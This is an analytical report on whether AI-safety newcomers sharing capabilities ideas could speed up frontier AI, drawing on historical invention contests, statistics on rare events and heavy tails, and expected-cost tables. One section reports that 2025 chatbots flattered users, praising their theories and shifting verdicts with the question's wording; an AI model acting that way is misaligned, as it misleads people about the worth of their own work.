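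The dispute is mostly about how much sooner capabilities improved because of safety researchers' work on RLHF. Researchers had trained systems on human judgements well before 2017, which supports Christiano's view that others would have developed the technique anyway. But ChatGPT's success depended on timing as well as technique, and nobody can say with confidence whether a version trained only by imitation would have attracted the same attention in 2022. We count RLHF as a real case of safety research improving capabilities, with a speed-up that could be anything from a few months to a couple of years. This shows that such cases exist, but there may still be very few of them.

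This is weak evidence about newcomers, though, because the idea was already inside a lab and didn't have to reach one through a stranger's post. Christiano was an experienced researcher, his co-authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and OpenAI applied the method to its own models.

A less direct case began in 2021 and 2022, when researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Evan Miller" and "Evan" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "Miller" comes next. The researchers were studying how Transformers work inside in order to make models safer.

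In December 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, introduced Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a state space model architecture. State space models can process long texts with less computation than Transformers, but they were worse at language. To find out why, the team tested existing ones on small artificial tasks, one of them based on induction heads. The models did badly at recalling and comparing earlier tokens, so the team designed H3 to fix that. Dao later co-created Mamba, a better-known architecture of the same kind, and several companies have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

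Here an outside group did use a safety team's finding about induction heads to improve state space models, a competitor to attention-based designs. But the group also used a second task, associative recall, in which a model must look up an item it has seen paired with another. That task came from older machine learning research and exposed much the same weakness. State space models had been improving for years, and their developers already knew that the models were weak at language. The induction-head research probably saved them some time, but they would probably have found the weakness without it. Most leading models still rely heavily on attention.

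One large case and one small one are consistent with LawrenceC's claim, if we take "very few" literally. Both came from research groups at frontier labs with strong records and plenty of resources. We don't know of a comparable case that started with a newcomer's post.

### What a lack of cases can prove

It's tempting to treat "no known cases" as a rate of zero. Statisticians have a shortcut for working out how large the rate could still be, called the rule of three. If an event has a probability p each time and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

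> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Suppose someone checks 300 alignment posts by newcomers and finds that none helped a frontier lab. The true rate could still be as high as 1% (3/300), since at that rate there would be a 4.9% chance of finding no cases in 300 posts. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 2,000 in the same way would require checking 6,000 posts and finding no cases.

The rule also assumes that the person would recognise every case, but labs rarely say where their ideas came from. If half of all cases stay hidden, the rate could be as high as 2% even when 300 posts include no visible case. Posts by the same few people on the same topic aren't independent, so 300 of them provide less evidence than 300 unrelated posts. One or two confirmed cases also raise the limit, to 2.1% for two cases among 300.

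The rule also applies to Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations. It seems likely that none of them came from a newcomer, although nobody has checked every author's career. If none did, newcomers could still be responsible for up to 3/36, or 8%, of the innovations of that kind that labs adopt. That share is very different from the chance that a newcomer's idea succeeds. If newcomers had contributed 3 of the 36 and had posted 10,000 ideas over the same years, their success rate would be 0.03%.

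## Outsiders' success rates and self-assessment in other settings

Governments and companies have several times asked the public for inventions and counted the submissions. During the First World War, the US Navy's Naval Consulting Board received about 11,000 suggestions, most about submarines. According to the National Park Service (2018), the board referred 110 to a subcommittee for evaluation, and only one went into production during the war, a pilot's seat mounted on gimbals that let instructors imitate the motion of an aircraft. Other histories put the number of suggestions nearer 110,000, so the success rate may have been about 1 in 110,000 rather than 1 in 11,000.

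The United States tried again in 1940 with the National Inventors Council, a panel of leading scientists and engineers. Time's *Crackpot Holiday* counted 29,300 submissions early in the Council's work, including a bomb full of skunk musk that would make an enemy crew too sick to defend their ship. A later newspaper feature, *Have You Any Ideas for 'Secret Weapons'?*, gave a total of 200,000 and described some successes, including a signalling mirror that airmen down at sea could flash at a pilot ten miles away and an army sergeant's field kitchen design, which the army accepted within 24 hours. But the feature credited most major improvements in weapons to expert technicians and engineers.

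Many of the 200,000 were the same idea. When German submarines were at their most dangerous, the Council received an average of 100 letters a day explaining how nets could protect merchant ships from torpedoes, though navies already used such nets.

Nobody seems to have a reliable total for the ideas that the armed forces adopted. Conway Coe, the commissioner of patents, said that the National Inventors Council rejected 99.9% of submissions and that the rest might be worth the forces' consideration. That would leave 200 ideas out of 200,000, but Coe was giving a round figure, not a count. Historians would struggle to improve on it. Cavicchi, in *The Mystery of the Classified and Missing National Inventors Council (NIC) Files*, found in 2003 that the National Archives still kept the files classified and that most of the inventors' letters no longer existed, with the surviving ones starting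 partway through T.

During the Second World War, Australia's Army Inventions Directorate received about 27,000 inventions, and the army accepted 127, or 0.5%. The Owen submachine gun, the best-known Australian weapon from an outside inventor, came from a young amateur whose first design the army had rejected in 1939. Some of the other rejected ideas may have been good too.

### The well and the beaches

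In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig sank and oil began pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which was responsible for the well, and the US authorities invited ideas from anyone who had one. The final count appears in Cortez and Rowe (2012), in *Alternative Response Technologies*, by two BP managers who ran the company's spill technology work. The public sent more than 123,000 ideas, of which 80,000 were about controlling the well and 43,000 about cleaning up the oil. Cortez's slides add that 470 of the clean-up ideas seemed worth a possible field test. The team tested or closely evaluated about 100 and recommended at least 45:

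> 45 / 43,000 ≈ 0.10%, or about 1 in 960.

Nearly all the rejections were made on paper, and almost half of the ideas that were tested or closely evaluated passed. The California State Lands Commission's *Deepwater Horizon Response Alternative Response Technologies Evaluation System* (2010) reports a similar pattern in an interim count, with 23 of 56 field-tested ideas recommended.

Not all of the 45 successes came from amateurs. The list in Cortez and Rowe's paper includes a sonar system from the Coast Guard's research centre, and spill responders' ideas went into the same database as everyone else's. Equipment suppliers sent in ideas as well as individuals, according to IMechE's *BP's oil cleanup website raises 120,000 ideas*. The success rate for people with no connection to the work was therefore probably below 1 in 960.

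It's also unclear why most ideas failed. A man who had sent one in posted his rejection letter in a forum thread, *Deep Water Horizon Oil Leak in the Gulf* (2010). The letter described his idea as "Already Considered/Planned, Not Feasible, or Not Possible", without specifying which. The difference matters for estimating harm, because a proposal that BP had already planned might work well, but sending it in changes nothing.

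BP's engineers came up with the cap that finally stopped the oil, and the public sent in hundreds and possibly thousands of similar ideas, according to Rowe's account, relayed by Federal News Network. Those people had a workable idea for an urgent engineering problem, but BP would have done the same thing without them.

Outsiders contributed more to the beach cleanup. Cortez and Rowe describe a sand-cleaning machine adapted from road maintenance and a device from the car-wash industry that cleaned 600 feet of floating barrier an hour. A distributor in Illinois saw large sand cleaners on the news and suggested a smaller one, made by a lawnmower company, that could reach places the large ones couldn't.

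A likely reason is that professionals had neglected clean-up for years. *Response/Clean-Up Technology Research & Development and the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, concluded that oil companies spent little or nothing on their own clean-up research. ExxonMobil reported spending about $60 million over 20 years on containment and clean-up together, compared with $1.05 billion on all its research in 2009. The industry's main spill response organisation had no research budget. A car-wash company could easily know something useful that nobody in the oil industry had looked for.

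Making language models cheaper to train is much more like capping the well, since many well-paid specialists already work on it full time. A newcomer's idea is more likely to be new and useful in an area of machine learning that the specialists have ignored. But if the area is neglected because it doesn't matter much to the labs, a good idea there won't speed them up much.

### Inventors who carried on

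The people in these counts had often spent no more than an evening on their idea. Independent inventors who pay for an expert opinion are more committed. In *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), the economist Thomas Åstebro followed 1,091 inventions that Canadians had paid a programme to rate for commercial prospects. Of these, 75 (7%) reached the market, and most of those lost money.

The programme's experts were good at recognising hopeless cases. Daniel Kahneman recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that only five of the 411 inventions that got the lowest grade reached the market, and none of the five succeeded. The AI researchers who struggled to rank published methods had a harder task, because all of those methods were plausible. If machine learning is similar, an experienced researcher who tells a newcomer that an idea won't work deserves more trust than one who says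 it looks promising.

In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007), Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza found that about half of the inventors whom experts had strongly advised to stop kept spending time on their invention, and about a third kept spending money. People who spend their own savings on an idea clearly believe in it, but so few of the worst-rated inventions succeeded that this belief is weak evidence that they are right.

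### Contests that outsiders win

Some research is much more favorable to outsiders. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani, 2010) examined 166 scientific problems that companies posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part. Solvers were more likely to win the further their own field was from the problem's field.

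This result is only limited evidence that newcomers' AI ideas are useful or could do harm, because the companies generally posted problems that their own researchers had failed to solve. Problems that the usual methods could solve never reached the website, so the contest selected for cases in which a specialist's training was of little use. Most of the solvers were also trained scientists, who were not new to research even when they worked outside their own field, as when a chemist solved a biology problem.

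Even under these conditions, most attempts failed. An earlier paper on the same contests found that contestants solved about 30% of the problems and that each problem received about ten submissions on average. If each solved problem had one winner, roughly 3% of submissions won.

In *The Value of Crowdsourcing* (2012), Marion Poetz and Martin Schreier compared ideas from professionals and customers. A baby products company collected about 100 ideas for feeding babies, roughly half from its staff and half from parents and other users. Executives who didn't know where each idea came from rated the users' ideas as more original and more useful to customers, though somewhat harder to carry out. The executives rated the ideas only on paper, and such ratings predicted very little when Si and colleagues had people carry out research ideas. The users also knew from daily experience where the existing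 products fell short, an advantage that most newcomers to machine learning lack.

People who use language models all day may have a similar advantage. The AI Dungeon players who discovered step-by-step prompting knew almost nothing about training models, but they had spent many hours watching one fail. If so, newcomers' observations about how to use a model are more likely to be valuable than their proposals for changing how it learns.

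| Setting | Ideas submitted | Successes | Rate | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Consulting Board | 11,000 | 1 | 0.01% | Produced during the war |
| Deepwater Horizon clean-up | 43,000 | 45 | 0.1% | Recommended for use |
| Australian Army Inventions Directorate | 27,000 | 127 | 0.5% | Accepted by the army |
| InnoCentive contests | About 1,700 | About 50 | 3% | Won the prize |
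| Canadian independent inventors | 1,091 | 75 | 7% | Reached the market |

The rates differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because "success" means different things. Selling a few copies of a gadget is much easier than getting a navy to build one. The rates also depend on how much effort it takes to submit an idea. People who have to pay a fee or write up a full solution usually drop weak ideas first, while a letter about torpedo nets takes little effort or money to send.

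The contests also had a precisely stated problem, a clear test of success and a judge who had to look at every entry. The stated problem directs people towards something an organisation wants, and the test lets them discard their own failures before submitting, so both should raise the quality of submissions. The judge affects only whether someone notices a good idea, and the wartime boards rejected nearly everything even though they had judges too.

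When someone posts a capabilities idea on a forum, usually no lab has asked for it, the author may not know what result would count as a success, and nobody at a lab has to read it. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest had none of these problems, yet OpenAI verified only 3% of entries for its leaderboard. The rates in the upper part of the table are the better comparison for an untested forum post, although even those come from organisations that read what people sent them.

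### Why a "dangerous" idea escapes criticism

Inventors who were rejected at least learned what someone else thought of their ideas, but a person who keeps an idea secret because it seems dangerous gets no such feedback. Beren Millidge argues that calling an idea dangerous cuts it off from everything that could show it to be ordinary, and as part of that argument he describes people who had unknowingly reinvented old ideas.

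Testing is one of the first steps people skip when they believe that advancing capabilities is wrong. A proper experiment is slow and fiddly to set up, and their belief gives them a respectable reason not to run one. Millidge adds that people in the alignment community often look down on the capabilities work that such a test would require. Without testing, people never find out whether their ideas work, and can't learn to tell the merely plausible ones from the good ones.

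Claiming to have a secret and dangerous idea also earns status, because it makes someone seem both clever enough to have thought of it and responsible enough to keep quiet. Since nobody else can examine the idea, nobody can show that the claim was exaggerated. Millidge compares such ideas to shares that traders can't "short", or bet against, and that therefore stay overpriced. He also gives an analogy that he admits is uncharitable, in which a party of socialist intellectuals all claim to have billion-dollar business ideas that their principles forbid them to use.

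Anyone who keeps an idea secret loses feedback on it, but only people who tell others they have a secret gain status. A newcomer who worries alone and says nothing gets no admiration and gives up whatever credit the idea might have brought. Such a person may well be overestimating the idea, but vanity is a poor explanation for the silence.

Millidge presents these points as tendencies he has seen rather than as measurements. The mechanism doesn't show that secret ideas are bad, because secrecy keeps both good and bad ideas from being tested and leaves their holders equally confident. It does predict that many people will sincerely believe their ideas are dangerous and have no way of finding out whether they are right.

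### Breakthroughs made with a chatbot

In 2025, feedback from chatbots began to make the problem worse. A growing number of people became convinced that they had made a major scientific discovery in long conversations with a language model. Chatbots had extensive scientific knowledge and tended to agree with users, which was persuasive to anyone who hadn't seen them agree with other people's theories too.

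A guide posted on LessWrong in September 2025 tried to help people with imaginary breakthroughs. Its author had read many posts that LessWrong had rejected, some of which added together quantities with completely different units. He made what he called a wild guess that chatbots might have increased the number of such people about tenfold. Another reader of the rejected posts noticed that many offered a clever idea without naming a problem that anyone else wanted to solve. We know of no count of how many rejected posts, if any, contained a useful capabilities idea.

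The guide recommends three checks, in order of increasing effort:

1. Give a written summary to a different chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations. Don't say that the work is yours, and decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it. Don't take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away.
2. Turn the idea into a specific claim that an experiment could prove wrong. Write down the expected result in advance, then run the experiment.
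3. If the idea survives, write the shortest and clearest version of it, publish the data and ask people for criticism.

The first check, asking a chatbot, is easy but unreliable. One commenter tried it on an old essay draft arguing that ageing is largely a defence against cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the draft masterful, while GPT-5 was more cautious and rated it moderately novel. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2 out of 10 for novelty because biologists had studied the trade-off for decades, and the commenter thought this was closest to the truth. Another person got a chatbot to rank a long, mostly machine-written text above several famous essays, then got the opposite verdict by asking for help filtering out spam from cranks. A verdict that changes with the wording of the question is hardly an independent opinion, though later models may flatter their users less than these 2025 ones did.

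Some commenters objected that the second check would reject real science. Darwin mainly explained existing observations, and theorists can do valuable work without running an experiment. The guide's author agreed that the standard was too simple, but feared that readers who had fooled themselves would seize on any exception. He also accepted that nobody can rule out a real breakthrough in advance. He pointed to studies in which human judges rated AI-generated ideas as highly as those of experts, though these judges also rated the ideas only on paper.

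The objection is weaker for capabilities ideas, because a claim that some change makes training cheaper is already a prediction, and its author can test it by running code. Another commenter wondered how anyone could believe they had made a big discovery in computer science without an algorithm that did something impressive. The main exception is an idea that would help only in very large models, which a newcomer can't afford to train.

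One reader's experience shows how fear of sharing work and lack of criticism can reinforce each other. The reader was deep in a chatbot-assisted project when the guide appeared, recognised many of its warning signs and felt humiliated. But the reader decided that the warning didn't really apply, because the chatbot had only helped to organise the reasoning. Experts didn't reply to the reader's messages, and the reader thought it unwise to post the work publicly in case the ideas were good. The reader then decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would at least have to look at it.

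### What alarm is worth as evidence

A newcomer who feels alarmed by an idea may reasonably ask whether the feeling is a sign of anything. It is evidence that the idea is dangerous only if people with dangerous ideas feel alarmed more often than people with harmless ones. The size of the difference is the likelihood ratio:

> likelihood ratio = P(alarm, if the idea is dangerous) / P(alarm, if the idea is harmless).

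Multiplying the odds that an idea is dangerous by this ratio gives the new odds once the alarm is taken into account.

Take the invented rate from the start of this report, at which 10 of 20,000 newcomers' ideas would do harm if shared. Suppose that 60% of people with a harmful idea feel alarmed, and 30% of people with a harmless one. The likelihood ratio is 2. Six of the 10 harmful ideas cause alarm, but so do 5,997 of the 19,990 harmless ones. The chance that an alarming idea is harmful is

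> 6 / (6 + 5,997) ≈ 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

When a newcomer is alarmed, the risk is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000, so 999 in 1,000 alarmed newcomers are still worrying about nothing.

If a flattering chatbot raised the two figures to 90% and 75%, the ratio would fall to 1.2 and the chance to about 1 in 1,700. More people with harmful ideas would feel alarmed, but alarm would be weaker evidence that an idea is harmful. If both groups felt alarmed equally often, it would be no evidence at all. The ratio could be below 1, because a person who knows enough to have a good idea probably also knows how often good-looking ideas fail.

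No study has measured these percentages. For alarm to raise the chance from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100, their ratio would have to be about 20. Even if everyone with a harmful idea felt alarmed, no more than 5% of people with harmless ideas could feel alarmed too. Millidge's many encounters with people who were alarmed about old ideas suggest that false alarms are common, though he didn't say how many people had ideas that didn't worry them.

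People's alarm about their own idea probably reflects how much it would matter if it worked. Someone who thinks of a way to halve the cost of training is more likely to be frightened than someone who thinks of a way to save 1%, whether or not either method works.

When a newcomer feels alarmed because an experiment succeeded, the experiment is the evidence. A newcomer who raises the estimate because an idea passed a small test, then raises it again because the result alarmed them, counts the same experiment twice.

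## Whether a few rare ideas outweigh the many useless ones

Even if 999 in 1,000 alarmed newcomers are worrying about nothing, the remaining one might have an idea that does more harm than thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose that one newcomer's idea in 100,000 would bring advanced AI forward by two years if its author posted it, and that the others would have no effect. These figures are invented. If newcomers post 10,000 ideas, the chance that none of them is dangerous is

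> 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

If each of 10,000 posts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a 730-day speed-up, the expected speed-up from all of them is 73 days. Newcomers would still probably see 10,000 harmless posts and conclude that posting is safe. Applied to that record, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how common dangerous ideas are, but not on how much harm one of them could do.

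### How a few cases dominate an average

A standard model of heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe wealth. If m is the smallest effect an idea can have, the share of ideas with an effect larger than x is

> P(effect > x) = (m / x)^α.

The exponent α controls how quickly large effects become rare, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. As long as α is above 1, the top fraction p of ideas accounts for p^(1 − 1/α) of the total effect. At an exponent of 1.1, the top 1% of ideas accounts for

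> 0.01^(1 − 1/1.1) ≈ 0.66, or 66%.

At an exponent of 2, it accounts for only 10%.

| Exponent | Share of total effect from the top 1% | Average effect, if the smallest is 1 | Ideas below the average | Ideas with an effect above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 11 | 93% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 3 | 81% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 2 | 75% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Under a Pareto distribution, every idea has some effect, but most newcomers' ideas have none. The table therefore applies only to ideas that are new, work at scale and get used. It shows how large their speed-ups are, not how often such ideas occur.

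Exponents as low as 1.1 do occur. The physicist Mark Newman's review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of wealth in the United States, where the richest 20% hold about 86% of the total. (Newman's notation adds 1 to the exponent, so he writes 2.1.) We know of no measurement of the exponent for AI ideas, so anyone who uses 1.1 for them is assuming a heavy tail.

### Why a short record looks too safe

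If the exponent is 1.1 and the smallest speed-up is one day, the true average is 11 days, and the top 0.1% of ideas account for 53% of the total speed-up. A record of 100 ideas then has a 90% chance of including none of these top ideas, and the average speed-up in such records is only about 5 days. Someone with such a record will typically underestimate the average by half or more, and won't be able to tell from the record that anything is missing.

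*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) makes a similar calculation for losses. At an exponent of 1.15, where roughly 20% of cases produce 80% of the total, more than 90% of outcomes are better than the true average.

Deaths in war are a real example. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimates the true average toll from the shape of the tail. When the data include smaller conflicts, the estimate is almost three times the recorded average. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the ratio at about 3.5 and reports that 96% of conflicts with more than 10,000 victims fall below the average. A historian who had studied only a few typical wars would therefore underestimate the expected toll of the next one.

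These estimates assume a maximum toll, since a war can't kill more people than are alive. Speed-ups also have a maximum, because an idea can't bring a result forward by more than the time others would have taken to reach it. If H is that maximum, and any larger effect counts as H, the average becomes

> average = m × (α − (m/H)^(α − 1)) / (α − 1).

Without a maximum speed-up, the average is 11 days at an exponent of 1.1 and 101 days at 1.01, and no one could distinguish these exponents using a small data set. If others would always have caught up within five years, the averages for the same exponents are 6.3 and 8.2 days. If they would have caught up within two months, the averages are 4.4 and 5.0 days. A maximum therefore makes the average much less sensitive to the exponent, and the average is lower the sooner others would have caught up.

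### Compact ideas and the work of applying them

In the essay that criticised secrecy, Millidge argued that a wide network of people makes most advances. A commenter on LessWrong replied that a few ideas, rather than a few people, matter far more than the rest. Quantum mechanics, general relativity and the training of very deep neural networks each rest on a few ideas that are short to state. Many people can share the much larger effort of working out the consequences, but that work depends on the original ideas. A small group can produce such an idea, and if it leaked, others could make large gains through routine work alone.

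This is a good reason to worry about forum posts, because a compact idea fits in one. As a participant pointed out, people who worry may see themselves as ordinary researchers who could stumble on something important, rather than as great scientists.

Another participant replied that most of the difficulty lies in routine work. Steelmakers succeeded long before they had a good theory of steel, and biologists took a long time to work out what followed from Darwin's theory. Deep learning succeeded largely through more computation and data, and its theory still hasn't caught up. The counterargument was that theories remain a bottleneck because nobody can apply one before someone has it. The participant who had stressed routine work conceded that dangerous compact ideas might exist, but wanted people to invoke them less often and more carefully.

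Both sides used deep learning as an example, and its history supports both. Training a many-layered network by gradient descent is a compact idea, but researchers had published it by the 1980s. It transformed AI only around 2012, once researchers had enough data and fast enough chips. Someone who independently thought of it in 1995 and posted it would have changed little. This history is less reassuring now, because frontier labs have the chips, data and staff to use a missing idea much sooner.

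### Shannon and the transistor

How much an idea speeds up progress also depends on how close others are to finding it. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of the transistor, invented in the late 1940s at Bell Labs, an American telephone company's research laboratory. Its inventors worried that an outside group would patent it first, since university laboratories, including one at Purdue, were also working on semiconductors. The transistor was enormously important, but someone else would probably have built one soon.

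Claude Shannon's information theory had no visible rivals. Engineers assumed that different kinds of messages needed different equipment. Shannon showed that the information in any message and the capacity of any channel can both be measured in bits. A channel can carry any kind of message with almost no errors, as long as the message doesn't exceed its capacity. The commenter thought that the transistor had rivals because many people could see the problem it solved, while hardly anyone saw that communication needed a general theory.

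Another participant doubted that Shannon had sped up practical technology much. Telegraph operators could usually guess the correct word in a garbled message, but one wrong letter could make an encrypted message unreadable. Shannon may have been among the first hundred people to face that problem, so others might soon have solved it. Shannon's defender replied that many people had worked on cryptography before Shannon, and that nobody had come up with anything comparable to Richard Hamming's efficient error-correcting code. Hamming shared an office with Shannon and published the code in 1950, within a few years of Shannon's theory.

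Hamming's code sends four bits of data as seven and can correct any single error. A simpler scheme uses ten bits, sending the four twice with an extra bit on each copy to reveal an error. A third participant argued that this 30% saving mattered little when hardware costs were falling quickly, and that such codes weren't practical before digital computers. The defender thought operators of early transatlantic telegraph cables could have used them by hand.

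Hamming's code is weaker evidence of Shannon's influence than it seems. Hamming took up the problem because a Bell Labs computer kept abandoning his weekend jobs when it detected an error, so he might have found the code without information theory. Shannon was probably far ahead of other theorists, but it is still unclear how much sooner engineers could build things because of him.

Most capabilities ideas are more like the transistor. Labs know that cheaper training is valuable, they can measure it, and many people are trying to achieve it. One LessWrong commenter reported second-hand that people at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had thought of step-by-step prompting and kept it secret because they thought it was too dangerous. Papers describing it appeared fairly soon afterwards. If the account is accurate, they were right that the idea was powerful, but their secrecy delayed it very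 little.

An idea like Shannon's would solve a problem that the labs hadn't recognised. It could produce a much larger speed-up, but readers would take longer to see its value because they would first have to recognise the problem.

### Theory that improves no current system

Millidge proposed that people should call an idea an infohazard only if they have strong evidence that it works in real systems at scale. Steven Byrnes objected that this test would miss the work he considers most dangerous. He believes that advanced AI still needs a major change of approach, and that progress towards it might not improve current systems. He compares those systems to aircraft in a world without rockets, where inventing rocket fuel would be real progress towards a rocket but wouldn't make any aircraft fly better.

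Byrnes thinks the most hazardous AI research comes from theoretical neuroscientists who work in obscurity on models that do nothing impressive. A full understanding of the human brain would show people how to build advanced AI, so each part of that understanding brings advanced AI closer, though one part may not be useful until researchers have the others.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that RLHF and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time in a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important in models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A test on 2019 models could have made both ideas look harmless.

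Byrnes's argument is a good objection to treating results at scale as the only warning sign, but it depends on his view that AI needs a new approach. If labs can reach advanced AI by improving current methods, the missing neuroscience may never matter. A newcomer also can't use the argument to tell dangerous theory from the much larger amount of useless theory. And publishing one part of a theory early speeds up the result only if researchers would otherwise have had to wait for it. If a theory needs ten parts and researchers will take another decade to find the other nine, publishing the tenth today may save no time.

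### How concentrated AI progress has been

A few innovations seem to account for much of the gain in training efficiency. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the move to Transformers makes up 72% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and Chinchilla scaling makes up most of the rest. Both came from large companies, Transformers from Google and Chinchilla scaling from its sister company DeepMind, but neither team was especially large. The Transformer paper had eight authors, including an undergraduate intern, and the Chinchilla paper had 22.

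By Barnett's estimates, the Chinchilla experiments used about 2,600 times as much computation as the Transformer experiments. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, the Chinchilla experiments would take eight H100 chips about a year and cost roughly $220,000. A newcomer could afford to repeat the Transformer experiments but probably not the Chinchilla ones.

Barnett's catalogue counts each of its 36 innovations once, however large its effect. Outsiders produced 11 to 17 of them, but if the 88% figure is right, outsiders account for at most 12% of the efficiency gain. The comparison is unfair to them because it leaves out advances such as FlashAttention, which came from a university and saves time without reducing the number of operations. Two large innovations are also too few to show where the next will come from. Even if outsiders produced half of all such ideas, there would be a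 25% chance that both came from insiders.

Epoch AI warns against relying too heavily on the Gundlach study, which extrapolates to training runs about 100,000 times larger than its own. But Epoch AI also finds it hard to explain rapid progress by a steady supply of new algorithms. Its post's author guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold each year. That would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but their designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. The post suggests that much of the gain came from better data and from using a few innovations at larger scales. Millidge had also argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

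In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, and switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 method cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gains would give a 44-fold cut, but their yearly rate for both changes together implies a cut of about 15-fold, so the two gains overlap.

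Much of the improvement in data came from work that looks routine. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset's developers selected pages from much broader collections, using more sophisticated filters. Developers can improve such filters by trying many versions and measuring the results.

The 12-fold figure may not hold for frontier models, because larger models can learn from lower-quality text. Patel and Han also think the main value of better model designs was to make larger training runs possible, which their small experiments couldn't measure. They started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest innovation in the Gundlach study. Together, the two studies suggest that one very large design change was followed by years of smaller changes and better data.

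Training models to reason may be a more recent example of a large innovation. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests. But DeepSeek matched o1 within months, so even this idea gave OpenAI only a short lead.

### Whether newcomers have such ideas

In his reply to Leake, LawrenceC anticipated the argument that a few insights matter enormously. He agreed that, if so, the absence of known cases doesn't prove that the expected harm is low. But he asked for a reason to think that alignment work would produce such insights, and he asked why insights deserve so much of the credit for progress when most were useless or misleading.

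He framed the question about credit using the Shapley value, which divides credit for a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. If a result needs an idea, a test and computing power, each gets a third of the credit. If two people have the idea and either would do, each person gets a twelfth, and the test and the computing power get five-twelfths each.

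However, an idea's share of the credit is a poor guide to the harm from sharing it. Withholding an idea blocks the whole result if nobody else has it, even if the idea deserves only a third of the credit, but changes nothing if a second person has it and doesn't withhold it. Tests and computing power could therefore deserve most of the credit for AI progress even if a few ideas that nobody else had made a large difference.

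Testing still matters a great deal. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. Even after a promising small test, a lab would have to pay for large runs to confirm an important idea.

A heavy tail for the whole field also doesn't mean that newcomers' ideas have one. Suppose that newcomers produce 99% of the ideas that have any effect, with an exponent of 2, and experienced researchers produce the other 1%, with an exponent of 1.1. The researchers would still produce more than 80% of the ideas with at least 1,000 times the smallest effect. Someone who saw a heavy tail in the field's biggest successes could wrongly conclude that newcomers were likely to produce the next big success.

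Nobody has measured either exponent, so newcomers' ideas could have a heavier tail than this example assumes. The AI Dungeon players' discovery of step-by-step prompting is weak evidence that they do.

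## How cautious a newcomer should be by default

A newcomer has to decide whether to post an idea long before anyone measures how heavy the tail of newcomers' ideas is. The decision requires only a comparison between what the post might do for AI safety and what it might do for capabilities. If a post brings advanced AI forward by a day, safety researchers lose a day in which to prepare for it. If it also gives them more than a day's worth of progress, they end up better prepared. Sharing is therefore worthwhile when

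> expected benefit, in days of safety progress > chance of harm × days of counterfactual speed-up.

The chance of harm is the chance that the idea is new to the labs, works at scale and gets used. In two invented cases, the harm would be a speed-up of 30 days. The first is the earlier example of an untested idea, which has a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing harm, so the expected speed-up is about 22 minutes. In the second, the newcomer also posts working code and repeated gains over a strong baseline. If half of such ideas are new to the labs, half of those work at scale, and labs use a fifth of the ones that do, the chance of harm is 1 in 20. The expected speed-up is then a day and a half, which is 100 times as much as in the first case, even if both posts describe the same trick.

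Everyone in the field loses those 22 minutes. If 1,000 people work on AI safety, a round number for illustration, they lose 15 researcher-days in total. A comment that saves the newcomer one wasted afternoon doesn't make up for that.

But the 30-day figure is pessimistic, because it assumes that a trick reaching a lab 30 days early makes advanced AI arrive 30 days early. Suppose the trick cuts a lab's computing needs by 10%. The lab saves three days' worth of computation over those 30 days, and after that it would have had the trick anyway, so advanced AI arrives about three days sooner at most. If we use three days instead of 30, the field loses about two minutes, or 1.5 researcher-days, from the untested idea and 3.6 hours, or 150 researcher-days, from the tested one.

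A post can plausibly bring at least 1.5 researcher-days of benefit. A 20% chance that a commenter saves the newcomer a week on a dead end is worth one researcher-day. If the feedback and contacts also raise by 1 in 1,000 the chance that the newcomer goes on to do ten years of safety work, that adds 2.5, for a total of 3.5. These figures are invented too, and a hostile reception could drive a newcomer away instead. But hardly any post about faster training would bring 150 researcher-days of benefit.

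### Which input matters most

The table starts from the untested idea with a 30-day speed-up and changes one input at a time. The evidence supports the ranges only loosely.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Expected cost to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the labs | 10% | 2% to 50% | 4 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| Works at scale, if new | 5% | 0.5% to 13% | 2 minutes to 56 minutes |
| Used, if new and works | 10% | 1% to 30% | 2 minutes to 1.1 hours |
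| Speed-up of advanced AI | 30 days | 0.7 to 730 days | 30 seconds to 8.8 hours |

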